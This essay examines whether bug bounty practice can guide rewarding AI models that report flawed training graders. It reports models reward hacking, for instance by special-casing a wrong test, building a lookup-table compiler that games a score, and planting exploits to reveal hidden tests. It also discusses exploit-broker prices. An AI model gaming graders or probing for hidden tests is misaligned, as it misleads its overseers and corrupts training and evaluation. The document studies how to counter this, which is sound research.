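# Bug bounties as a precedent for rewarding AI systems that report flawed graders

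## How a bug bounty works, and what it would mean to offer one to a model

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who privately report vulnerabilities in a product, which are software faults that someone could use to do harm. Ordinary bugs, such as a button in the wrong place, usually earn nothing. Someone who finds a vulnerability could keep it secret, publish it, use it to break in, or sell it on the exploit market to brokers, governments and criminals who buy vulnerabilities in order to use them. Companies, open-source projects and governments run bounty programs so that people who find vulnerabilities can be paid for reporting them instead.

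Several writers on AI safety have proposed bug bounties for AI training. A model in training receives scores from a grader, which may be a set of tests, a program or another model. Graders contain mistakes, and a model can sometimes score higher by exploiting a mistake than by doing the task. Under the proposal, the developer would reward the model for reporting the mistake. Companies have thirty years of experience in paying people to report bugs, and some of what they have learned should apply to models. How much applies depends on how similar the situation of a model scored by a grader is to that of a researcher looking for bugs in a product.

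### One report, from discovery to publication

Suppose a researcher has an account with an online shop and notices that changing one digit in the web address of her invoice brings up a stranger's invoice. Before going further, she reads the shop's program page, which sets out the scope: the sites and apps where the company will pay for reports of flaws, the kinds of flaw it excludes, and the methods it forbids. In nearly all programs, the company also promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules, while the same probing outside a program can lead to legal threats.

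She then submits a report through a private channel, with the steps needed to reproduce the flaw. Companies usually also want an exploit, a working method of using the vulnerability, because a demonstration is harder to dispute than a description. An employee of the shop, or of a platform it has hired, then triages the report, which means deciding whether it is real, new and serious. The employee repeats the researcher's steps, and if they don't bring up a stranger's invoice, the report is invalid. If somebody else has already reported the same flaw, hers is a duplicate and normally earns nothing.

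A report that passes review gets a severity rating, often on a standard scale from 0 to 10 based on how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much damage that would do. The company then pays the reward it has set for that rating. Its developers fix the flaw, and once customers are safe the researcher can usually publish what she found. Some programs pay only if she stays silent, which critics dislike because it lets a company hide the flaw from the public.

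The researcher is in a weak position because she has to disclose the whole flaw before she knows how much the company will pay for it. The company then decides whether the flaw is new, how serious it is and what it is worth. The arrangement depends on her expecting the company to judge fairly.

Most of this was already in place in October 1995, when Netscape offered prizes for bugs in the test version of its Navigator 2.0 browser. According to Newsbytes (1995), only the first person to report a bug could win, Netscape decided which security bugs counted as significant, and the prize depended on the class of bug, up to $1,000. Minor security bugs earned merchandise. Nine years later, Mozilla's *Program harnesses power of the open source community to identify security vulnerabilities* (2004) announced $500 for each critical security bug, with the foundation's staff as judges. In July 2005 the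 security company TippingPoint opened the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities in other companies' software and passes them to those companies to fix before it makes anything public. HackerOne, which dates from 2012, and Bugcrowd, which started at about the same time, host bounty programs for many clients and pay out the sums the clients set. Google, which runs its own program, says it paid more than $17 million to 747 researchers in 2025.

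### A grader that is wrong

Now the model. In reinforcement learning, the kind of training at issue here, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that behaviour like that of the high-scoring attempts becomes more likely. Take a small coding task. The written specification asks for a function `is_prime(n)` that returns True when n is a prime number and False otherwise. The grader runs hidden tests, among them these two:

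```
assert is_prime(5)
assert not is_prime(7)
```

Seven is prime, so the second test contradicts the specification. An attempt scores 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise, so a correct function scores 0. Adding a line that returns False whenever the input is 7 raises the score to 1. Adding that line is reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the intended task.

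The example comes from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which altered the tests of existing coding benchmarks to conflict with the task descriptions, so that a model could pass only by taking a shortcut. The models could read the tests, though, and hiding them cut the rate of successful cheating to nearly zero. A model can special-case a hidden test only if it has found out what the test checks.

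Models often do find out what hidden tests require. SWE-rebench V2, an open collection of coding tasks for training, listed every hidden test by name, with its result, after each failed submission. A model may also remember what a test requires. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 benchmark tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description never asked for, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. Suppose the prime task has an ordinary leak through its feedback. The model submits a correct function, reads in the feedback that `is_prime(7)` should have returned False, and may submit again.

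At this point the model could resubmit the correct function and score 0, or add the extra line and score 1. It could also write that the test for 7 contradicts the specification and show that 7 has no divisors besides 1 and itself. This is a flaw report, which is a statement, with evidence, that the grader is wrong or open to exploitation. An ordinary grader isn't designed to handle flaw reports and would score this one 0. A designer who wanted flaw reports could give them any score, which is called the reporting reward.

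### How often graders are wrong

Experts keep finding mistakes like the one about 7 in the most widely used coding benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks drawn from real software projects, which engineers had already screened once for bad tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these tasks that the company's o3 model did not reliably solve. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found material faults in 82 of them (59.4%). That percentage does not describe the whole benchmark, because the audit targeted tasks that models tend to fail. But the 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the 500 even if every task outside the audit is sound.

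The faults are ordinary. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the task description, so a correct solution that uses another name crashes before any test runs. In another, the tests cover three bugs but the description covers only one.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* repeated the exercise on SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark the company had recommended as a replacement, and estimated that about 30% of its 731 public tasks were broken. One of the four fault types, a task description that contradicts what the tests require, is the one in the prime example. A team of researchers working with AI agents counted 200 broken tasks, and a team of software engineers reviewing by hand counted 249. Competent people disagree over whether a grader is wrong even when they have the code, the tests and a reference solution, and anyone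 who pays for flaw reports will have to settle many such disagreements.

Flawed graders can be repaired, but it takes a lot of work. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), 23 engineers spent 404 hours ruling on suspected faults, and the team repaired 391 tasks and threw out 89. Some of the repaired tasks still have the opposite fault, which is that their tests accept wrong answers. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had a model attack 100 of the repaired tasks and found 23 whose tests would pass a program that behaved differently from the reference solution. The number of flawed graders found also depends partly on which model is looking. On the older SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 found such faults in 22.4% of 49 tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them in 57.8%.

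Training environments get less public scrutiny than benchmarks. The best record of their flaws comes from *Avalon-M1*, in which Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model across 147 environments and audited its attempts every one to three days. They merged 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories. That total overstates the number of wrong graders, since it includes fixes for crashes, timeouts and agents interfering with each other's files. But 60 repositories leaked some form of the reference answer to the model, and 34 contained misgraded or broken tasks, some of which no solution could pass. The team found many types of fault in the model's attempts before finding them in the code, and concluded that "the policy" (the model in training) "is the most thorough auditor". This is probably the best argument for a bounty, because the model is already finding the flaws, and the developers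 learn of them by sifting through tens of thousands of transcripts.

### Whether models exploit them

In one of those environments, the agent built a C compiler that was mostly a lookup table. It ran an existing compiler on the public test programs, stored the outputs, and made its own compiler recognise those programs and return the stored results. This compiler scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best honest attempt.

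Such behaviour varies widely with the setting. Zhong and colleagues told models to put the specification ahead of the tests and to stop and explain if they found a flawed one. GPT-5 still exploited 76% of the tasks in one set built from SWE-bench, where solutions span several files, but only 2.9% in a comparable set of short programming problems. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, measured how often models take shortcuts when an honest solution is available, and found rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained mainly by reinforcement learning, had the highest rate. DeepSeek-V3, which shares its architecture and initial training, had a rate of 0.6%. The two models differ in other ways too, so the gap only suggests that reinforcement learning contributed. All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026.

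In a recent example, METR (2026), an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated attempts in which the model cheated, either by exploiting bugs in the evaluation or by using strategies that the task ruled out.

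| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these measurements robust. The detected cheating rate was higher than for any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the hidden tests, deliberately creating the kind of leak described in the prime example.

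METR was measuring a finished model, so the cheating made its measurement unreliable. Cheating during training also affects the model itself, because the score feeds back into it. Rajan examined 873 transcripts from the data used to train an open coding model, all selected because their solutions had passed the tests. AI reviewers judged 6.9% of the solutions to be wrong. Some were presumably honest errors, but at least one contained a special case for the exact path that the test checked, and the model was trained on that solution too.

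### What it means to pay a model

A bug bounty works because researchers expect to be paid. The researcher already wants money, so the table of rewards can influence whether she spends her weekend looking for flaws and whom she tells about them. The company pays her only after she has made those decisions.

A training reward works differently. It is a number that the training algorithm uses after an attempt to adjust the model's weights. The model doesn't need to know the number or want it. The adjustment makes behaviour more likely if it scored above average and less likely if it scored below.

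A stripped-down calculation shows how far this is from a price list. Treat the model as choosing among three behaviours on the prime task: submitting the correct function, special-casing the test, and reporting the flaw. In the simplest form of this kind of training, the expected push on the model's tendency towards a behaviour *a* is

push(*a*) = *p*(*a*) × (*R*(*a*) − *R̄*)

where *p*(*a*) is the probability of the behaviour, *R*(*a*) is its reward and *R̄* is the average reward over all attempts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that out of 100 attempts 60 submit the correct function, 38 special-case the test and 2 report it, and that the designer pays 1 for a report, the same as the exploit earns. The average reward is then 0.40. The push towards special-casing is 0.38 × 0.60 = 0.228, and the push towards reporting is 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.012. The two behaviours pay the same, and training promotes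 the exploit nineteen times as strongly, because the exploit is nineteen times as common. Doubling the reporting reward to 2 only brings the ratio down to about seven. If no attempt ever contains a report, the push towards reporting is zero at any price. A person who has never reported a bug in her life can still respond to an advertisement.

If the designer does nothing, a flaw report scores 0 against an average of 0.38. By the same formula, training then makes reports rarer, just as it makes the correct function rarer. Something similar may have happened in *Avalon-M1*, where nothing rewarded agents for reporting to people outside their group. During training, the agents' reporting to human overseers fell in two of three test scenarios. Zarov and colleagues suspect that the missing reward caused the decline, but their experiments do not isolate the cause.

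In some versions of the bounty proposal, the developer tells the model in advance that a good flaw report will receive more reward than an exploit. One objection is that this promise gives the model no reason to report flaws, because reward is a quantity in the developer's update rule and a model has no built-in preference for updates with larger rewards. The developer could first train the model to care about reward, but that would give the model a standing motive to hack it.

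This seems right about promises, at least by default, but it doesn't apply to the reward itself. Reinforcement can work even if the prospect of a reward doesn't tempt the model, as long as the model sometimes reports flaws, and a developer can usually bring that about by asking. Instructions have large effects on how models treat flawed tests. Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating on one set of contradictory tasks from 92% to 1% by changing the prompt, without offering a reward, and some of the models they tested would flag a faulty task when given a way to do so. Once instructions have raised reporting well above 2 attempts in 100, there are reports for a reward to reinforce. Whether models would keep reporting without the instruction would need to be tested.

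Promising a model a reward for reporting flaws may sometimes work. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason at length about the evaluation it was in, and a model that thinks about how it will be scored might well respond to information about the scoring. But a model that reports flaws because reporting scores higher will probably go back to exploiting them wherever it thinks that scores higher.

Mistakenly rewarding a false report also has different consequences in training than in a bug bounty. A company that pays $500 for a convincing report of a nonexistent flaw loses the money, and the researcher may or may not try again. But when a developer rewards a model for such a report during training, the model becomes more likely to write another.

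## Setting the payment against what exploitation pays

A reward for reporting a flaw has to compete with what the finder could gain by exploiting it. For a researcher who can break into iPhones, that is mainly the price a broker would pay, and for a model with a flawed grader, it is the score the exploit would get. Software vendors get plenty of reports even though they rarely match the brokers' prices, but researchers accept less for reasons that mostly don't apply to a model. The vendors' experience is therefore weak evidence that a modest reward would be enough for models.

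### What vendors and brokers offer

The most expensive flaws are phone and browser zero-days, which are vulnerabilities the vendor doesn't yet know about. One vulnerability is seldom enough to take over a modern phone, so attackers link several into a "full chain". A zero-click chain works without any action by the victim, while a one-click chain requires the victim to open a link.

Brokers kept their prices private until 2015, when Zerodium, a company in Washington, published the first full price list. *New zero-day startup offers $20 million* reports that Zerodium offered up to $1 million that year for tools to hack iPhones, and that Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, offered $3 million in 2018. In 2019 Zerodium raised its top Android price to $2.5 million, which put Android exploits above iPhone exploits for the first time. CERT-EU's *Android exploits commanding higher price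 than ever before* (2019) suggested that improvements in Android's security might be the reason. In January 2025 Zerodium replaced its website with a single page containing an encryption key, and it has published no prices since.

Vendors have raised their offers too. Apple doubled its top award to $2 million in November 2025. Google raised its top award for Android devices from $1 million to $1.5 million in spring 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*, and kept its award for a full Chrome exploit chain at up to $250,000. The broker prices below come from TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege*, which collected the public price lists as they stood in early 2026.

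| Target | Vendor's top award | Crowdfense | Zerodium's last list |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone, zero-click chain | $2 million | $5–7 million | $2 million |
| Android phone, zero-click chain | $1.5 million | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| Chrome, full chain | $250,000 | $1.5 million (desktop) | $500,000 |

On these figures, Crowdfense pays about three times as much as the vendors for phones and six times as much for Chrome. But the flaws in each row are similar rather than identical, and the conditions for payment differ. Google pays the full $1.5 million only for an attack that survives a restart and targets the security chip in its own Pixel phones. Apple adds bonuses for flaws in test versions of its software and for attacks that get through Lockdown Mode, a setting for likely targets of spyware. These bonuses can take an award past $5 million.

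The Chrome award was also limited in number. OKDiario's *Hasta 20.000 dólares por un solo error* reports that Google's rules allowed only four full-chain bonuses and that Google had awarded all four by 16 October 2026. Anyone who completes a fifth chain would apparently get only the rewards for individual flaws, which go up to $20,000, while Crowdfense lists $1.5 million.

Brokers' published prices are less reliable than they look, because they are maximums and also serve as advertising. In 2023, Operation Zero, a Russian broker that sells only to Russian buyers, offered $20 million for exploit chains that took over iPhones or Android phones. By early 2025 it was offering $2.5 million for similar tools. In March 2025, SecurityWeek reported that it was offering up to $500,000 for a one-click exploit of the messaging service Telegram, up to $1.5 million for a zero-click exploit and up to $4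 million for a full chain. According to SecurityWeek, Operation Zero's chief executive told a reporter that two other brokers, Zerodium and Crowdfense, were probably paying more than their published prices.

Actual sale prices rarely become public. In one exception, SecurityWeek reported, citing a US government statement, that Operation Zero paid $1.3 million in cryptocurrency for eight exploits an employee had stolen from his employer. That averages about $162,500 each. Stolen exploits may sell at a discount, and some of the eight may have been minor, but the average is far below the millions on the price lists.

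### Why researchers report for less

Peter Williams, the thief in that case, was sentenced to 87 months in prison. Most sellers are in a better legal position because they sell flaws they found themselves, which is lawful in many countries. But the law still limits whom they can sell to. In February 2026 the US government sanctioned Operation Zero and its owner, so Americans can no longer do business with the company. Baker McKenzie describes the sanctions as the first use of a 2023 law against the theft of American trade secrets.

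A researcher who sells a flaw to a broker also has to keep it secret, because the broker's customers pay for a flaw that nobody else knows about. A researcher who reports it to the vendor can usually publish it, give a talk about it or show it to an employer after the fix. TrendAI, which runs the Zero Day Initiative, says its payments are lower than a broker's partly because its sellers get public credit, and partly because they know the information will go to the vendor for repair and won't end up in spyware. TrendAI has an interest in saying so, since it buys flaws at the lower price, but the explanation is plausible.

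A sale can also fall through. In *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (2007), security researcher Charlie Miller described two of his own attempts to sell. One buyer agreed to pay $80,000 for his Linux exploit if it worked on a particular version of the system, but Miller eventually took $50,000. The other attempt involved a PowerPoint flaw, which lost its value when Microsoft patched it before he could complete a sale. This can happen to any vulnerability, because the vendor or another researcher may find it at any time, and the seller runs that risk for as long as negotiations last.

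The last reason exploit buyers pay more than bounty programs is that a finished exploit takes more work. Apple says that the spyware chains used against iPhones cost millions of dollars to develop, so a $7 million price isn't all profit. Vendors will often pay bounties for something less finished. In 2025 Google gave its top Chrome award to a researcher whose exploit succeeded 70–80% of the time, according to SecurityWeek's *Chrome Sandbox Escape Earns Researcher $250,000*. A spy agency that gets one chance at a target would probably want better odds. Crowdfense also buys partial chains, but pays proportionally less for them, as Security Affairs reported.

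AI is reducing the labour needed to build exploit chains. In October 2026 Google paid the security company XBOW $250,000 for a full Chrome chain that its researchers had built in six days with an OpenAI model (Cubbins, 2026, *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit*). Google had already dropped some smaller Chrome bonuses in the spring because, it said, AI had made the techniques they rewarded almost routine. If a chain that once took a year now takes a week, less of the broker's price goes on labour and selling becomes more tempting. But broker prices may fall as more people learn to produce chains, and it's too early to tell which effect is larger.

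A vendor may also have good reason not to match a broker's price. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) argues that the value of a report depends partly on the chance that an attacker would have found the flaw before the vendor's own staff found and patched it. Paying $5 million for a flaw that nobody else was going to find would protect no one, unless the finder would otherwise have sold it.

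Almost none of this helps the designer of a training reward. Special-casing the number 7 in the prime task takes one line of code. The model needs no buyer, gets the reward at the end of the same attempt and doesn't risk prison. It may still avoid exploits because of its earlier training or its instructions. That reluctance determines how often the model exploits the grader at the start, but it won't last indefinitely if exploiting the flaw keeps scoring higher than reporting it.

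### Whether higher rewards bring more reports

The evidence that vendors get more reports by paying more is weak. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) compared about three years of the Chrome and Firefox programs. Google spent $580,000 on 501 bounties, while Mozilla spent $570,000 on 190. Mozilla paid a flat $3,000 per bug, according to Softpedia's account of the research. Google's payments averaged about $1,160, with small amounts for most bugs and large amounts for a few.

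So the program with the lower average price bought more reports. Perhaps the chance of a large prize attracts people more than a reliable medium one. Mozilla has since moved toward large prizes, and in 2020 it announced a starting reward of $8,000 for flaws that escape the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page away from the rest of the computer. But two programs are a very small sample, and the browsers differed in popularity and in how many bugs they had left to find. Finifter and colleagues found that most people who earned a reward from either program had earned only one. Few of them can have been living on bounties, so the exact price may not have mattered much.

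Comparing more programs doesn't solve the problem by itself, because companies don't set rewards at random. A company whose easy bugs have run out may raise its rewards because it is getting few reports. High rewards will then coincide with few reports, even if every increase brought in more. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for Good*, tried to get around this by applying instrumental variables to data from HackerOne. This method needs an outside factor that shifts rewards but doesn't otherwise affect the number of reports. The analyst then uses only the differences in reward that this factor explains.

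They estimated a price elasticity of supply of between 0.1 and 0.2 for the median program, which means that a 10% higher reward brings in 1% to 2% more valid reports. If the estimate holds for large changes, doubling the reward would bring in only about 7% to 15% more. They concluded that researchers have strong motives besides money. The result depends on the assumption about the outside factor, which data can never fully confirm, and it describes ordinary company programs, not the market for million-dollar iPhone exploit chains.

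In 35 public bug bounty programs on HackerOne, a researcher's chance of finding another vulnerability in the same program fell faster than the payoff for finding it rose. This gives researchers a reason to move to a new program even if the old one pays more.

Google changed its base reward for memory bugs in Chrome twice in 2026, which might have provided a useful test, but it hasn't published the number of reports it received between the changes. In the spring it cut the base to $500, and researchers complained to SecurityWeek that some rewards were a tenth of what they had been. In October it raised the base to $2,000 (Help Net Security, *Google quadruples Chrome bug bounty base pay*, 2026). It also applied the new rates to reports sent after 30 April that it hadn't yet assessed (Gangwar, *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs*, 2026). AI tools were increasing the supply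 of reports over the same months, so the counts would be hard to interpret even if Google published them.

I would not expect these elasticities to carry over to models.

Security researchers differ in the smallest bounty they will accept, so a small increase wins over only a few more of them. In training, every attempt goes through the same update rule, so the designer should expect something closer to a threshold, a reward level below which reporting dies out and above which it can replace exploitation.

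### Finding the right price

Before most of today's bug bounty programs existed, Schechter (2002) proposed in *How to Buy Better Testing* that a vendor offer a low reward for a new vulnerability and keep raising it until someone claims it. The unclaimed reward measures the product's security. If a $50,000 reward has gone unclaimed for months, finding a flaw probably costs more than $50,000.

Ozment (2004) pointed out in *Bug Auctions* that offering a reward that rises over time is a kind of auction. A tester who has already found a flaw can wait for the reward to rise, but a rival may claim it first. The vendor therefore gets a good price only if testers believe they have competition.

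Kannan and Telang (2005), in *Market for Software Vulnerabilities? Think Again*, objected to private firms that buy vulnerabilities and warn only their paying clients. Such a firm has a motive to let information leak, because its warnings are worth more when everyone else is in danger. In their model, an unregulated market of this kind almost always left society worse off than a public body that paid nothing and warned everybody. The objection has little force against a vendor that buys flaws in its own product in order to fix them, and an AI developer that pays for reports about its own graders is in the same position.

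### Smart contracts, where the stake is public

Schechter's rising reward is a way to discover an unknown sum, but with smart contracts anyone can look the sum up. A smart contract is a program that holds digital money and pays it out according to its code. It runs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, so anyone can see its balance. A bug that lets a caller withdraw other people's money can be worth that whole balance. The thief needs no broker, and usually nobody can reverse the payment.

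If a smart contract holds $10 million, a finder with no scruples would want a bounty of nearly $10 million, and an owner who paid that would lose almost everything the bounty was meant to protect. Immunefi, a bounty platform for smart contracts, recommends a top reward of 10% of the funds at risk. That is enough only for finders who don't want to steal or who expect trouble getting away with the money.

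Breidenbach, Daian, Tramèr and Juels (2018), in *Enter the Hydra*, designed a contract for which a small bounty could satisfy even a thief. It works as follows:

1. Several developers separately write the same contract from the same specification. Each version is a "head".
2. A coordinating contract receives every request and passes it to all the heads.
3. If all the heads give the same answer, the coordinator carries it out.
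4. If any head disagrees, the coordinator cancels the request, pays the bounty to whoever sent it and halts normal business. An emergency procedure, written in advance, then takes over and can, for example, return the money to its owners.

Suppose there are three heads, and one lacks the check that a sender has enough money. Someone tries to transfer 100 coins from an account that holds 10. Two heads reject the transfer and the third approves it, so the transfer doesn't happen and the sender collects the bounty. An attempted theft therefore has the same result as a report. Nobody has to triage it, because the disagreement proves that at least one head is wrong.

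Older systems that run several versions of a program often take a majority vote and carry on. Hydra requires all versions to agree, so a single faulty one can stop the whole contract. That would be dangerous for an aircraft in flight, but a contract can usually stop safely.

To steal the money, an attacker has to find a request that fools every head in the same way. Breidenbach and colleagues call the difference between finding a flaw in one head and finding one that works against all of them the exploit gap. A stripped-down calculation shows why the gap allows a smaller bounty. Suppose a researcher has found a flaw in one head of a contract that holds *V*. If she keeps quiet and goes on searching, she has a chance *p* of turning it into a theft. If she fails, she can come back for the bounty *B*, and there is a chance *r* that nobody else has claimed it by then. Leaving aside the cost of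 searching, she does better to claim the bounty now if

*B* > *p* × *V* + (1 − *p*) × *r* × *B*

Suppose, with invented figures, that *V* = $10 million and *p* = 1%. If a rival is certain to claim the bounty while she searches (*r* = 0), any bounty above $100,000 is enough, which is 1% of the money at risk. The minimum rises to about $198,000 if the bounty has an even chance of surviving (*r* = 0.5) and to about $917,000 at *r* = 0.9. If she is certain to get the bounty later (*r* = 1), it has to be the full $10 million, because she loses nothing by waiting.

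An attacker on a blockchain may come close to that certainty. Requests are often visible before they take effect, so someone keeping a flaw secret can watch for another person's claim, copy it and pay to have the copy processed first. Breidenbach and colleagues therefore added "submarine commitments", which hide a claim among ordinary transactions until it's too late for anyone to get a copy in first. They built two working examples, a digital token and a simple game.

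The scheme depends on *p* being small, which depends on the heads failing independently. If each head independently has a one-in-ten chance of containing a given mistake, someone who finds it in one of three heads has a one-in-a-hundred chance of finding it in both of the others. If programmers tend to make the same mistakes, so that each of the other heads has an even chance of sharing it, that chance rises to one in four, and the bounty has to be at least $2.5 million.

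Programmers tend to make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two universities write 27 versions of one program, ran them all on a million inputs, and found that versions failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. Requiring every version to agree before money moves still helps, because an error gets through only if they all fail in the same way, but it can't catch a mistake in the specification, which every version will reproduce.

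### When reporting beats exploiting

A flawed grader resembles a smart contract in that the developer knows what an exploit pays. Call the exploit's score *h*, and let *d* be the chance that the developer catches the exploit and scores it 0. Call the reporting reward *b*, and let *q* be the chance that the developer accepts a true report. Assume that each attempt either reports the flaw or exploits it, and that a rejected report scores 0. (A penalty for rejected reports would make reporting less attractive than it is here.)

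A report then earns *b* with probability *q* and otherwise nothing, which is *q·b* on average. An exploit earns *h* unless the developer catches it, which is (1 − *d*)·*h* on average. Reporting beats exploiting when

*q·b* > (1 − *d*)·*h*

In the prime task, special-casing the test scores 1, so *h* = 1. Suppose the developer catches one exploit in five and accepts seven true reports in ten. The exploit is worth 0.8 on average, and *b* must exceed 0.8 / 0.7, or about 1.14. A report has to pay more than full marks, because the developer wrongly rejects more true reports than it catches exploits. The smallest sufficient reward for other values, still with *h* = 1, is:

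| Chance that an exploit is caught (*d*) | *q* = 0.9 | *q* = 0.7 | *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 | 1.43 | 2.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 1.14 | 1.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.40 |

Some graders give scores outside the range 0 to 1. A reporting reward of 1.14 would be negligible compared with the score of more than 1,000 that the lookup-table compiler earned in *Avalon-M1*, so the designer has to set *b* to match the scale of each environment's scores.

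Reports don't become common as soon as the condition is met, because training still favours whatever the model already does often. With *d* = 0.2, *q* = 0.7 and a reward of 1.5, a report now earns 1.05 on average and an exploit 0.8. But with the earlier mix of 38 exploits and 2 reports in 100 attempts, training still reinforces exploits about twelve times as strongly as reports.

Reports gain their advantage later in training. Suppose training has eliminated the correct function, which scores 0, and left 98 exploits and 2 reports. The average reward is 0.805, slightly more than an exploit earns, so training makes exploits less common and reports more common. With a reward of 1 instead of 1.5, a report earns 0.7, the average is 0.798, and training pushes the frequency of reports towards zero. The inequality therefore determines which behaviour eventually dominates, and the starting frequencies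 affect how long that takes. In a real training run, reports this rare could disappear by chance first, unless instructions had already made them more common.

The designer also needs realistic values for *q* and *d*. Human programs show that *q* can be low even for competent reporters. In *justafewbugs*, Li-Yates (2026) says he sent 95 reports to Google's Android program, about 95% of them with a working demonstration, and received $250 in total. He also says that Google fixed eight of the flaws after closing his reports as duplicates or harmless. This is one researcher's account of his own dispute, so it can't establish the program's general rate. But duplicates alone can lower *q* substantially, and Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports that they have risen to 15 times their 2023 level.

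A developer can measure both quantities by planting known mistakes in some graders and counting how many true reports it accepts and how many exploits it catches. The measured *d* will probably be too high, because models find different exploits and training favours whichever ones the developer misses. If the developer catches 20% of exploits overall but never catches one particular kind, reporting has to be worth at least as much as using that kind, and the required reward rises from 1.14 to 1.43.

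Setting *b* very high doesn't remove the need for careful estimates, because the developer will sometimes accept a false report, which earns the same *b* as a true one. Suppose the developer accepts one false report in ten and *b* is 5. Reporting a good grader as flawed then earns 0.5 on average, which is more than the model would get by attempting a task that it solves 30% of the time.

Raising *d* avoids this problem, and Hydra suggests one way to do it. The developer could commission a second set of tests for the prime task, written separately from the same specification, and give credit only to programs that pass both. The function that special-cases 7 passes the first set and fails the second, so it scores 0. The correct function fails the first set and also scores 0, but the developer can see from the disagreement between the two sets that something is wrong with the task. As with Hydra,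 this works only to the extent that the two authors make different mistakes. If the same model writes both sets, they may well reflect the same misreading of the specification.

A vendor has no comparable way to make selling exploits less profitable. It can't set a broker's price, and making its product more secure tends to push that price up, because working exploits become scarcer. *New zero-day startup offers $20 million* gives this as one reason for the rise in prices. The developer of a grader sets the reporting reward and also has considerable control over what an exploit earns. If it catches 60% of exploits and accepts 70% of true reports, a reporting reward of 0.6 is enough to make reporting more rewarding than exploiting. That is less than the 1 that a correct solution earns under a sound grader, so a model that can do the task has no reason to look for flaws to report instead.

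## Deciding which reports to pay: proof, severity and duplicates

The value of a reporting reward depends on the reporter's chance of collecting it. A researcher who finds a real flaw can still go unpaid because she couldn't demonstrate it, because the company thought it was minor, or because someone else reported it first. A developer who rewards a model for reporting flaws will need some version of the rules on proof and severity. The rule against paying for duplicates makes sense for a company with a limited budget, but it does harm in training.

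### Proof moves work to the reporter

In most bounty programs, a report should include at least a reproducer, which is a list of steps or a short program that makes the flaw appear. The triager can then run it and look at the result, instead of guessing what the reporter did and trying variations until something breaks. The reporter has already seen the flaw, so she can usually write down the steps with less effort than a stranger would need to rediscover them.

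A reproducer may show only that a program crashes, and many crashes are harmless. Apple generally pays nothing for crashes caused by trying to use an empty memory address, since attackers can seldom exploit them. To find out whether a crash is dangerous, someone has to try to build an exploit from it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation report, studied exploits from a private company whose developers took a median of 22 days to turn a vulnerability into a working exploit. One in ten took more than 90 days. A bounty program that requires an exploit shifts this work to the researcher, but it will lose some true reports from people who can't do the work or don't want to.

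AI has made this kind of proof much easier to produce. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over networks. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, he writes that reproducers used to be a complicated part of a reporter's work and are now "just a prompt or two". A reproducer is therefore weak evidence of the reporter's effort, but it's still good evidence that the flaw exists, provided the triager runs it.

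### Apple's Target Flags

People can still disagree about how much control a working exploit gives an attacker, and the reward usually depends on that. Apple addresses this with a system called Target Flags, according to MacRumors' *Apple Introduces $2M Bug Bounty for Spyware-Level Exploits* (2025). The name comes from capture-the-flag competitions, in which players prove they have broken into a system by retrieving a token from inside it.

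The main kind of flag is a set of random numbers. The device picks them each time it starts and stores them in a part of memory that every program can read. Suppose a researcher claims that she can make a flawed program read from any memory address she likes. To prove it, she does the following:

1. She looks up the random target address.
2. She uses the vulnerability to make the flawed program read from that address.
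3. The program crashes, and the device records in a crash log which address the program was trying to reach.
4. She sends Apple the log and the exploit.

Although the number isn't secret, a program would almost never go to that address by accident, so finding the address in the log shows that the researcher sent the program there.

Other flags cover other levels of control. A researcher can show that she controls a register, one of the small slots that hold the values a processor is working on, by making the random number appear in it. Apple pays the full award for this only if she controls all 64 bits of the value, and a partial award if she controls more than 32. She can show that she controls what the program runs by making it jump to the target address. The kernel, the core of the operating system, has separate numbers.

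A crash log isn't enough proof by itself, because anyone can write a program that looks up the number and then crashes itself, as Apple's own sample code does. Apple therefore also requires an exploit that uses the vulnerability to reach the flag.

A second kind of flag is an entry Apple added to the database that records which apps may see a user's photos and other private data. The entry normally holds a 0 and has no effect on permissions. To capture this flag, a researcher who can write to the database changes the 0 to something else, and a built-in command then lists the database as modified. On a Mac, Apple pays $5,000 if the attack uses an unsandboxed app and $10,000 if the app has to escape a sandbox. A researcher who gets access to the protected photos without capturing the flag receives $1,000.

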